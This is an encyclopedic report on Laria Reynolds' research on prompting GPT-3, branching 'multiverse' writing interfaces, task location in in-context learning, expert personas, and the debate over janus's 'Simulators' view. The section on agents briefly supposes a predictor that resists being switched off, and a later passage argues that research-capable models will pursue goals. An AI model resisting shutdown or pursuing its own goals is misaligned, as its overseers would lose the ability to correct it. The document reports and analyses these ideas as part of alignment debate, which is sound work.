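# Laria Reynolds on prompt programming, role play and the simulator view of language models

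## GPT-3 experiments and text as a branching tree, 2020–2021

Laria Reynolds is an AI researcher who has written about how people steer large language models and how to describe what those models do. In February 2021, Reynolds and Kyle McDonell released two papers about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. One is about writing instructions for it. The other, *Multiversal views on language models*, treats the text a model could write as a branching tree. "Role play with large language models", which Murray Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds published in *Nature* in 2023, describes chatbots as playing roles. Reynolds also co-authored a blog post, a testing tool and a 20-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, a group that builds language models for anyone to use.

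### From probabilities to prose

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a comma. Given some text, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. It produces nothing else. To get prose out of it, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. The random pick is sampling, and the text a person supplies at the start is the prompt. For a prompt *x* and a continuation of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the single steps:

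P(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Since every step involves chance, the same prompt can lead to a different text on every run.

GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model, trained only to predict the next token of existing text such as web pages and books. A base model given a question may continue with an answer, or with more questions, as an exam paper would. The chatbots most people know today have also had post-training, often with reinforcement learning, which turns a base model into an assistant. Early GPT-3 users had no assistant to talk to, so they had to write an opening whose likely continuation was what they wanted.

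### Learning to use GPT-3

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let selected people send it text through an API, a connection for other programs. Many others had to wait for access, and some of them used AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which players type what their character does and a model writes what happens next. In 2020 AI Dungeon gave paying users "Dragon", a model built on GPT-3, and people began to test GPT-3's abilities by playing.

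AI Dungeon was a bad test of GPT-3 because the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2, its much smaller predecessor. The game's creator, nickwalton00 (2020), explained on August 2, 2020 that this was meant to prevent back-door use of OpenAI's API. His company had also fine-tuned Dragon, or trained it further, on its own dataset. Some of what people concluded about GPT-3 that summer was therefore about a different system.

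Users with direct access to GPT-3 published their results. Gwern Branwen's web page "GPT-3 Creative Fiction" collected the model's poems, dialogues and parodies, along with advice on prompts, and by July 15 readers of the forum MetaFilter were discussing it in a thread titled *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020). Another user, in the blog post *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, ran four slightly different story prompts five times each to show how much the output quality varied. The user argued that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". This is logically correct, and a useful corrective for anyone who tries a model once and gives up, but it also makes claims about hidden ability very hard to refute, since there is always another prompt to try. Reynolds and McDonell's paper on prompt programming discusses the same problem.

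According to EleutherAI's current account of its history, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it that same summer, in July 2020, as a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 openly. In a first-anniversary post, EleutherAI (2021) described the start as a hobby project that nobody expected to get far. The group released the Pile, a training dataset of over 825 GiB of text, around New Year 2021, and two models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in March. In the same post, EleutherAI gave safety research as a main motive, because outsiders cannot study the risks of models that companies keep to themselves.

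In a 2021 post on the EleutherAI blog about "factored cognition", Gao, McDonell, Reynolds and Stella Biderman tested whether GPT-3 could solve arithmetic problems in small steps that it could not solve in one go. The problems were bracketed sums such as (9 * 2 + 7) * 1 − 1, and each few-shot prompt contained ten solved examples. GPT-3 got 15.4% of the simplest problems right when the examples showed only the final answers, and 66.35% when they showed every intermediate step, so that GPT-3 wrote out steps of its own. At the third level of nesting, the figures were 1.6% and 17.2%.

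To test whether the longer answer helped only by giving the model more computation, the team also padded the direct version with blank tokens to the same length. Accuracy fell slightly, to 13.9% on the simplest problems, which suggests that the written steps themselves helped. But on MathQA, a set of word problems with five answer options each, GPT-3 never scored much above the 20% expected from guessing, with or without worked solutions in the prompt.

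The testing tool is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, software that runs the same set of tests on different models. Its first archived release is EleutherAI's *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation* (2021), and *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists Reynolds among that release's authors. *GPT-NeoX-20B* presents a 20-billion-parameter model which, as far as its makers knew, was the largest of its kind with public weights. Reynolds is one of the paper's 17 authors and is credited, with Gao, Leahy and McDonell, for the part on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, but not for any of the engineering. According to the alignment discussion, language models are poorly described as coherent agents, but a suitable prompt, such as a story about a character with a goal, can still make a model simulate one.

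### Text as a tree

The second of the February 2021 papers came out of several months of building writing software on GPT-3. The workshop version, which is mostly about an interface, appeared that April in the proceedings of the ACM Intelligent User Interfaces (IUI) workshops.

Sampling from a language model is random, so one prompt can produce many different continuations. Someone who wants a story normally samples only one. Reynolds and McDonell suggest keeping several, then sampling several continuations of each, and so on. This produces a tree with the prompt at its root, in which every path from the root to a tip is one complete story. They call the tree a multiverse, after the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe.

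The comparison to many-worlds is more of an image than an argument. A language model's tree can be described with ordinary probability, without quantum theory. A writer can also go back and try another branch, which nobody in the many-worlds picture can do.

Reynolds and McDonell draw a more useful distinction between two sources of branching. In an example invented for this report, the prompt is "Mara read the letter twice, then put it in the fire." The sender is unidentified and could be a blackmailer or an old lover, so different continuations will contradict each other about who it was. Reynolds and McDonell call this uncertainty about the present scene interpretational multiplicity. Even if the sender is a blackmailer, Mara might still pay, run, or go to the police. They call uncertainty about what follows from one fixed scene dynamic multiplicity.

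In symbols, which are not in the original, let *s* stand for a full account of the present scene and *c* for a continuation:

P(c | prompt) = Σₛ P(s | prompt) · P(c | prompt, s)

The first factor covers the interpretational part and the second covers the dynamic part. The formula helps a reader sort the branches, but it shouldn't be taken as a description of how the model works. The sampling procedure doesn't choose a sender before continuing the story, so the sender stays undetermined until a sampled token settles who it is, perhaps three pages later.

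Reynolds and McDonell think human readers do something similar. At each point in a novel, a reader wonders whether the hero will escape and whether the mysterious mentor was wicked all along, and these unrealized possibilities are part of the text's meaning. Writers have to manage them, and the proposed software would show them, including ambiguities the writer had never noticed.

Splitting the text three ways at every token would produce 59,049 versions after ten tokens. Splitting at regular intervals produces fewer versions but ignores the content. At many points only one next token makes sense, and GPT-3 often gave it a probability above 99%, so a forced second branch there would be incoherent. Reynolds and McDonell propose adaptive branching, which samples distinct tokens until their probabilities add up to a set threshold.

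For example, suppose the threshold is 0.75. If the text so far is "Once upon a" and "time" has a probability of 0.99, the first draw almost certainly yields "time", which passes the threshold alone, so the program makes one branch. If the text later reads "She opened the door and saw a" and five tokens each have a probability of 0.2, three draws total 0.6 and a fourth brings the total to 0.8, so the program makes four branches. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it makes two or three branches, depending on the order of the draws. On screen, the tree has long unbranched stretches between clusters of branches.

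A weakness of the rule is that probabilities can also spread over synonyms such as "big", "large" and "huge", and branches that start from those words may tell the same story.

The prototype had one view of the tree and another that showed a single path as ordinary text. Writers could search, bookmark passages, and group branches into chapters. They could also give a passage two parents, so that separate storylines rejoined, or loop a story back on itself. A model that only adds text to the end cannot create these structures, and Reynolds and McDonell wanted people to do things that the model did not do.

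Their reason was that when an interface made it easy to generate text but hard to edit it, users drifted into picking from the model's output, much as they would in a text adventure game. Such interface flaws could "overwhelm or damage" users' feeling that the work was their own.

The evidence that the tool helped anybody write is weak. Five people tested it, producing the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3, and three of them reported a creative freedom they had not imagined. There was no control group and no comparison with plain GPT-3, and nobody outside the project rated the stories. Reynolds and McDonell write that the early results leave "no doubt" about the power of language models as writing assistants, a much stronger claim than five enthusiastic users can support. They also found long stories surprisingly easy to keep consistent, even though GPT-3 could take in only a limited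 stretch of text at once. They attribute this partly to curation, and a user who discards every continuation that contradicts the first chapter is responsible for much of the consistency.

### Branching interfaces since then

Loom became the usual name for tools of this design. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, describe it as an interface that arranges a model's outputs as a tree of sampled continuations. *Narrative Studio* (2025) adds an automatic search that extends the promising branches of a story, whereas Reynolds and McDonell left that choice to the writer. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) applies branching to programming, where its appeal is that a separate branch keeps abandoned ideas out of the main conversation. In a controlled experiment with 30 software scenarios, branching raised response quality by 2.5% and cut the amount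 of text in the model's context by 58.1%.

*Conversations in Space*, a field study by Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a follow-up that offers evidence about users. The team first interviewed eight heavy users of chatbots, seven of whom had trouble trying out an alternative without losing their place. One kept 15 to 20 ChatGPT tabs open at a time, and another typed "BRANCH:" into the chat as a marker. The team then built CanvasConvo, which shows the same conversation as a normal chat and as a map of branches, and gave it to 24 other people for five days. CanvasConvo ran on post-trained models such as GPT-5, so the study provides evidence about branching as a way of working, but hardly any about what a base model can do for a novelist.

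Participants liked the interface, giving it an average score of 78.9 on a standard usability questionnaire, against a benchmark of 68, and 96% found it easy to return to earlier parts of a conversation. But they didn't branch much. The logs contain 79 branches, about 3.3 per person, and none went deeper than two levels. Even that number probably overstates how much people would branch on their own, because every participant had to complete a guided task that encouraged them to make several branches. Chat accounted for 47.2% of recorded actions and the map for 28.3%. One participant never took to the map, out of habit, and another "didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know". A third wanted a way to merge two ideas, a feature the 2021 prototype had.

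Ownership had been a concern in 2021, and 65% of participants now felt that the ideas they developed were their own. That was the lowest figure among the questions about control and authorship; 83% felt in control of the conversation. There was no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot for the same work, so it is unknown whether branching raised or lowered either number.

Ye and colleagues did compare their tool with a baseline, though they used a different sort of tree. Its forks are explicit decisions, such as whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else, and the answers at the tips depend on the choices along the way. This avoids the "big" and "large" problem, and in Reynolds and McDonell's terms the user settles the interpretation first. Fifteen students worked on philosophy, poetry or rules for AI behavior, first with a baseline (ChatGPT, or for the rules a ranking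 of four sample answers) and then with the tree. All five in the philosophy group revised their essays after using the tree, and one reversed their answer. Since the tree always came second, extra time to think could account for some of that. One of the five had been "almost worried that I was losing the plot" among so many branches, but still called the tool very helpful.

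## The 2021 paper on prompt programming and later tests of its claims

GPT-3 usually did better when its prompt contained solved examples of the task. OpenAI treated this as a form of learning and titled its 2020 paper on the model "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued instead that GPT-3 had already learned tasks such as translation during training, and that the examples mostly indicated which of those tasks to do. They called this task location.

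Ten pairs of sentences contain far too little French to teach anyone the language, so GPT-3 must have learned its French vocabulary and grammar in training. Reynolds and McDonell started from this point and went on to argue that a good zero-shot prompt, which has no solved examples, could match or beat a few-shot prompt, which has a few.

### The translation experiment

They had the time and budget to test one task, translation from French to English on a standard dataset called WMT'14. They used Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3, and scored the translations with BLEU, which compares a machine's output with a human translation. BLEU takes the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the human version, written p₁ to p₄, and combines them:

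BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is too short. A perfect match scores 100, and a sentence left in French scores close to 0.

Reynolds and McDonell wrote two new prompts. The "simple colon" prompt labels the French sentence "French:" and ends with the label "English:". The "master translator" prompt gives the French phrase, followed by a statement that a masterful translator flawlessly translates it. They also reran OpenAI's prompt, because OpenAI's published scores might not be reproducible through the API.

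| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompt, published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples beat the rerun of OpenAI's prompt with ten examples, 33.3 to 27.9. On Babbage it lost, 23.5 to 25.1, although the master translator prompt beat the rerun there. Adding a single example made the colon prompt worse on both models. After reading the outputs, Reynolds and McDonell concluded that GPT-3 had treated the example as an earlier part of one continuous text, so its content affected the translation.

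The best evidence for task location is that adding ten examples to the colon prompt barely improved its score. The examples raised the score of OpenAI's prompt by 9.2 points on each model, but that of the colon prompt by only 0.6 on Babbage and 0.1 on Curie. If the examples had taught GPT-3 something about translating, they should have helped with both prompts.

Still, the test covered one language pair and two models, and every new prompt scored below OpenAI's published results with 64 examples. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run 64 examples because of API limits. Their rerun with one example also scored far below the published result, so the two setups differed in some way.

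Model size may explain part of the gap. OpenAI had not said how large Babbage and Curie were, and Reynolds and McDonell assumed 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) lists them as 1.3 and 6.7 billion. If those figures are right, Curie's 33.3 should be compared with the published 36.4, which is closer but still higher. Size can't explain the whole gap, since OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 31.6 with one example and Curie only 24.1.

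With OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, GPT-3 often failed to translate at all. It wrote another French sentence instead, or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that if such outputs were excluded, prompts with 0 and 64 examples would score about the same. They recommended that benchmarks report results both with and without these failures. They didn't run this check on their own data, though it would have tested task location more directly than the test they ran.

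### Methods for writing prompts

The rest of the paper is mostly advice on finding openings that a human writer would naturally continue with the desired result.

The simplest method is direct specification, which means naming or describing the task. The four words "Translate French to English" cover every possible French sentence without listing any. The colon prompt is also direct specification, because its layout makes the task clear.

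Demonstration means giving solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell recommend it when a task needs an unusual format or is easier to show than to describe. They don't think zero-shot prompts are always better, despite the paper's subtitle, "Beyond the Few-Shot Paradigm".

Reynolds and McDonell suggest using a memetic proxy for intentions that are hard to spell out. This is a known character or situation that stands for all of the intentions at once. Suppose a user wants GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes. A prompt that lists these wishes may lead to a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps telling the other, with growing exasperation, how wrong they are. Reynolds and McDonell would instead set up a conversation between a teacher and a student, because readers already expect a teacher to do these things and GPT-3 presumably predicts that a teacher will.

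The exasperated speaker is an example of a more general problem. GPT-3 predicts how anyone might continue a text, not how one particular person would. This idea later became central to the simulator view of language models. A good prompt therefore has to rule out the continuations the user doesn't want. If a prompt asks for a translation and then gives a French sentence, the next sentence could easily be more French. A line break and quotation marks around the sentence help, but a French passage can contain both. Adding the label "English:" after the sentence works better, because more French would be very odd there.

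If a question needs reasoning but the first token of the reply has to be the answer, the model must work it out in a single pass through the network. Reynolds and McDonell recommend phrases that put the reasoning first, such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices". They warn against an early verdict because the text after it will only justify it. To get a usable answer at the end, their program checked after every token how likely GPT-3 was to write "Thus, the correct answer is" next. When that probability peaked, the program inserted the phrase.

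Writing a separate prompt for every task takes time, so they also proposed metaprompts, general prompts that lead the model to write its own procedure for a specific task. One of them is just the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They tested it by asking GPT-3 for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x*x. The right answer is 81, because f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 81. GPT-3 wrote out steps, but it gave 27 in the first line, then correctly noted that f(3) is 9 and repeated 27. This is the kind of early verdict the paper warns about.

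Another metaprompt, the "Expert Generator", is a short story in which the narrator types a question into a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer it, living or dead, real or fictional. GPT-3 fills in the kind of expert needed and then a name, and the narrator puts the question to that person. When the question was how humankind should ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, GPT-3 filled in a description of someone who had thought a lot about the problem, followed by the name Elon Musk. A story is likely to name someone famous, who isn't necessarily the best-qualified person.

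Reynolds and McDonell did not test any of these reasoning prompts or metaprompts on a set of problems. They called the paper exploratory, and other people did the testing.

### Task location against learning from examples

Task location has a natural form in probability theory. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* describes a line of research that treats examples as evidence about which task produced the prompt. In symbols:

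P(answer | examples, question) = Σ P(task | examples, question) · P(answer | task, question)

The sum runs over all the tasks the model learned in training. Examples change only the first factor, the model's estimate of which task it has been given, and not the second, how well it does each task. If the model genuinely learned from examples, it could also learn a task that wasn't in the sum.

One way to test this is to give the model examples with wrong answers, which still show what kind of task it is but can't teach the model to do it. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. They replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy usually fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. They count 12 models, but these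 are six language models with two scoring methods each, and they ran GPT-3 on only six of the datasets.

Other changes lowered scores more. In the models that predicted the label directly, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Without the pairing of texts with labels, models did about as well as they did with no examples. Min and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell in support of the view that the ability comes from training, but they reject the idea that examples are therefore unnecessary. They consider examples the easiest and least ambiguous way to tell a model what to do. They also acknowledge exceptions to the averages. On one set of financial news phrases, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

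Pan and colleagues showed that the result depends on model size. They tested three families of models, including GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets with correct labels, random labels or arbitrary symbols. The symbols might replace "positive" with 3 and "negative" with 7, and the prompt didn't describe the task, so the model had to learn what they meant from the examples. Small models did about as well with random labels as with correct ones, which fits task location. With larger models and more examples, accuracy stayed flat with random labels but rose with symbols. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well with symbols as with correct labels.

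So large models do learn something from examples, though perhaps not much. A model that works out that 3 means "positive" still relies on its training to recognize a positive review. Pan and colleagues concede that the models may be mapping the new pattern onto familiar concepts, which would be a more advanced kind of task recognition.

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) later studied attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, they scored each head on how strongly its output pointed toward the set of possible labels, and on how strongly it favored the correct label over the others. Different heads scored high on the two measures. Induction heads, which researchers had long considered the most important for learning from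 examples, mainly helped the models recognize the task. The top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for recognizing the task, but only around the top 50% for picking the right label, about what chance would give.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that restoring a model's internal representation of a task was enough to make the model do the task, with no instructions or examples in the prompt. This is an even more literal kind of task location. For tasks with several linked steps, though, the models relied on more spread-out representations.

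*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) deals with tasks that never appeared whole in training. A model can't locate such a task, but it may be able to perform it by combining smaller tasks it knows. This preserves part of the 2021 view but makes it harder to refute, since almost any new task can be broken into familiar pieces.

*CL-bench* (2026) is a harder test than one that uses arbitrary labels. Its 1,899 tasks depend on new knowledge supplied in the prompt, with about 17 checks per task on average. In February 2026 the best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Since the designers excluded anything from training, those successes required some learning from the prompt, though GPT-5.1 evidently did this poorly. Task location explains GPT-3's translations well, but not everything newer models do with a prompt.

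### Stepwise prompts

The advice to have the model reason before answering has held up better than any other part of the paper. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* with one fixed sentence, "Let's think step by step." After the model wrote out its reasoning, they used a second prompt to get the final answer, much as Reynolds and McDonell had inserted "Thus, the correct answer is".

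The main model was text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 with some post-training. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Kojima and colleagues also tried Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 sentence about splitting the problem into steps. It scored 72.2%, so it already provided most of the gain of the later, more famous sentence. "Let's think" on its own scored 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, so the wording mattered.

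Kojima and colleagues describe the earlier sentence as a task-specific example that Reynolds and McDonell did not measure. They are right that it was not measured, but calling it task-specific is a little unfair, because Reynolds and McDonell call the sentence generic in their 2021 paper and apply it to a verbal analogy question as well as to f(f(3)).

The same experiments are relevant to the dispute about examples. Eight examples showing only questions and answers brought text-davinci-002 to 33.8% accuracy on MultiArith, far below its score with the zero-shot sentence, but eight examples with worked solutions brought it to 93.0%. Good examples still worked better than the sentence, as they had when GPT-3 solved bracketed sums with worked steps in its prompt. Having the model write out its reasoning didn't help on every test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, accuracy fell from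 68.8% to 64.6%.

The benefit of asking a model to reason step by step has since shrunk. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, added "Let's think step by step" to prompts for 20 models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GPT-4.1 scored 86.8% without the sentence and 87.0% with it. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, its score fell from 80.3% to 67.7%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring program, which looked for the first thing in a reply that resembled an answer and so had more chances to pick the wrong letter in a long reply.

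Khan and colleagues left out the newer models trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer. These models work in steps without being asked. Developers now train models to follow Reynolds and McDonell's principle, so users have much less need to put it in a prompt.

### Expert characters and accuracy

The 2021 paper offers little evidence that opening a prompt with "You are an expert in...", which became very common, produces more correct answers. Its one measured example, the master translator prompt, scored 3 points higher than the plain colon prompt on Babbage and 0.4 points lower on Curie. The teacher in the memetic proxy example was meant to make GPT-3 thorough, clear and critical, not more knowledgeable.

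An expert character had good reason to help a base model, which will continue a bad translator's text as readily as a good one's. Post-training already pushes a model toward competent answers, so an expert character has less to add. The later tests described here mostly concern models with post-training, so they provide little evidence about whether expert characters helped GPT-3.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested models from four families on 2,410 factual questions and found no improvement from adding a persona to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert personas with nine models on 27 tasks in math, reasoning and factual knowledge, and the results were somewhat better. Depending on the model and the kind of expert,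 the persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. In many of those tasks, it made no significant difference. In one of the best cases, Llama 3.1 70B with an expert chosen to fit each question, accuracy improved in 37% of tasks.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Comparing one expert prompt with one plain prompt may therefore measure little more than the effect of changing the wording.

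In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) separated the effects of personas on knowledge and on style. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one case, a model correctly found the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a math expert. On open-ended tasks, where another language model graded the replies, expert personas improved writing, role play and information extraction, but hurt coding. A "safety monitor" persona raised refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. This pattern fits the original idea of a memetic proxy quite well, since a character can convey how to behave but can't supply missing knowledge.

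Hu and colleagues also tested two models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. Almost any persona improved the models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert persona matched to the subject helped no more than a random one. The extra text seems to have prompted more reasoning regardless of which persona it described.

The most favorable results come from Khan and colleagues, who combined expert roles with step-by-step instructions. GPT-4.1 scored 82.7% on AQuA-RAT with an expert role, compared with 80.3% with a plain prompt. But they chose the role for the larger OpenAI models by trying eight on GPT-4o-mini and keeping the best. When GPT-4.1 chose its own role, it scored 68.5%.

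They report gains of up to 44 points. The largest was for Gemma 3 12B on AQuA-RAT, where its score rose from 23.2% with the step-by-step sentence alone to 67.3% with a role as well. The questions have five options, so 23.2% is close to guessing, but the model could evidently do math, since it solved about 85% of the GSM8K problems without a role. Its replies to the plain prompts probably came in a form that the scoring program misread, and the role prompt fixed that. Reporting such failures separately, as Reynolds and McDonell had recommended in 2021, would show how much of the gain was real.

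## Language models as simulators, and cyborgism, 2022–2026

Reynolds and McDonell compared GPT-3 to "a superposition of authors" in their prompt programming paper, because it predicts how anyone might continue a text. They advised users to guess how GPT-3 will continue a prompt by imagining who would write such a text and why. A user can do this without believing that the model itself is like a person.

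In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell also compared a language model to the physicist David Deutsch's imagined virtual reality generator, a machine that could compute how any physical environment would develop. They thought GPT-3 was a crude first approximation of this machine, since a user could describe a scene in words and get many versions of what happened next.

### Agents, oracles, genies and tools

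In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Simulators*, a long post about what kind of AI a language model is. Writers on AI safety already sorted AIs into several categories, mostly familiar from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An agent acts to achieve a goal, an oracle gives true answers, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does one particular job. According to janus, GPT can behave like any of these but isn't well described by any of them. Here janus uses "GPT" to mean any model with GPT's design that is trained to predict the next token.

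GPT can write the plans of a smuggler, but it will as readily write the customs officer who catches the smuggler. Both characters have goals, and both disappear when the scene changes. One could still say that GPT is an agent whose only goal is to predict text. Such an agent should want easier text to predict, and it should resist being switched off. janus sees no reason to expect this of GPT, because its training gives it no chance to benefit from such behavior. During training the model reads text that already exists, and each prediction gets a penalty:

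penalty = −log P(the token that actually came next)

The model never writes anything during this training, so nothing it writes can earn a reward for its consequences.

GPT doesn't fit the oracle category because people write false things, and a good predictor of their text has to predict those too. It can follow instructions like a genie, but text in which someone gives an instruction and someone else obeys it is only a small part of what people write. GPT also wasn't trained for one job, unlike a tool such as Google Maps, which was built for navigation.

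janus also rejects "mimic", on the ground that a model can learn more from a set of examples than any single example contains. The main evidence was the Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions from records of earlier play. janus wrote that it had achieved top results after training on random play. A commenter who had run that experiment replied that it reached only 4% of the performance it had with expert data. The general point may still be right, but this was a bad example of it.

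### Simulators and simulacra

janus instead proposes the category of simulator, a rule that extends a text one step at a time. janus calls the characters and processes that appear in the text simulacra, and compares the simulator to the laws of physics and a simulacrum to a person taking a test. If the person fails, nobody takes it as a failure of the laws of physics, which also govern the people who pass.

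It is therefore misleading to say "GPT got the question wrong", because GPT was continuing a particular text, and a different opening might have led to a right answer. This explains why people kept finding abilities in GPT-3 that earlier tests had missed. The comparison with physics is imperfect, though, because knowledge works differently in the two cases, as janus acknowledges. A student's knowledge is in the student's brain, while much of a simulacrum's knowledge is in the network that generates it, and no prompt can bring out a fact that the network never learned.

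Janus uses this picture to derive the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. It builds on the older orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal. If such agents can exist and behave predictably, a good enough predictor can predict them. Better prediction doesn't make a model's characters better at getting what they want, since a good predictor also has to predict incompetent people.

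The thesis assumes that training produces a model that only predicts. A network might instead acquire some other aim that happens to give good predictions during training, and janus lists this as an open problem. The claim that training optimizes each step only for predicting the next token also needs qualifying. The researcher Alex Turner pointed out in the comments that a network's computation on early tokens feeds into its predictions of later ones, so training also adjusts that computation to improve the later predictions.

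### The objection that GPT is a predictor

The best-known objection is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

Suppose a web page contains the line "8633, 89, 97". Its author chose two prime numbers and multiplied them, which takes a few seconds. A model that reads from left to right has to predict 89 from 8633. If it has only learned what such lists look like, it may spread its probability over all 21 two-digit primes. To do better, it has to factor 8633. Trying each prime in turn would take 24 attempts to reach 89. Once 89 is in the text, the model can find 97 with a single division. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT won't manage this with very large primes, but training still rewards any progress toward it.

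Predicting a person's mistake is also harder than making it, because the model has to account for both the right answer and how that person tends to go wrong. Authors may also spend hours on a paragraph that the model must predict token by token, with one pass through the network for each. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task keeps rewarding greater ability beyond the human level, and that it would be surprising if GPTs thought the way people do.

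The first conclusion is sound, but it doesn't contradict *Simulators*, where janus also says that a model can surpass the people whose text it learned from. The second is more of a guess, because a hard training task shows what training rewards, not how a particular network handles the task. Yudkowsky ends by declaring that GPTs are not simulators, but his examples don't establish this, as a reviewer of the post complained. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a later essay, makes a similar complaint about the word "predictor". People are also predictors in one sense, because their brains constantly predict what their senses will report, but this is a poor description of what they think about.

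Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, relied on Yudkowsky's argument in a review posted under *Simulators*. He called the post's core thesis wrong and blamed the post for several bad predictions by its readers. Some had concluded that language models could never exceed human ability. Others thought that larger models would only copy human writers more faithfully, and so would not be dangerous.

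Habryka compares a language model to an actor, who does much more than simulate a character. The actor thinks about the historical period, notices which scenes will be difficult, and may solve a problem as themselves before working out how the character would have solved it. A network that produces a convincing character could likewise be doing many things the character never does.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, replied that Habryka had misread the claim. On Steiner's reading, sampling from GPT is the simulation. The text is the simulated world's current state, and GPT supplies the rule for getting from one state to the next. This reading doesn't require the network to contain a small copy of the world that it runs forward to find the next word.

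Habryka answered that almost any system that works in steps would then count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, which plays chess by looking ahead through possible moves. Steiner still saw a difference. Given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero plays the strongest move it can find, while a model trained to predict games would continue the way Carlsen would be likely to.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, took a middle position. Shah's rule of thumb for base models was to work out what kind of process probably produced the text so far and expect the model to continue as that process would. Shah said this is false if taken literally, since whoever wrote a list of primes knows the factors and GPT may not have that information. Shah also agreed with janus's own later view that the post's claims are mostly obvious and uncontroversial.

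Steiner's reading is easier to defend, but it makes the theory much weaker. Read this way, the theory gives people useful words for the difference between a model and its characters, and good reason to try another prompt after a failure. But it explains almost nothing about how the network arrives at its probabilities, which people would need to know to predict the network's behavior in an unfamiliar situation.

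### Whether a simulator is safe

Some readers concluded that if GPT has no goals, people could use it to do alignment research without worrying that it would turn against them. The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen publicly made a version of this argument and later retracted it. Gillen had reasoned that current language models were useful without pursuing goals, so future ones could be too, as long as they received little reinforcement learning.

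Gillen now thinks the mistake was extending this to models capable of original research. Such research involves obstacles that nobody has met before. To get past them, a system has to choose actions based on where they will lead, which amounts to pursuing a goal. A model that can do such research can therefore pursue goals, regardless of how developers trained it.

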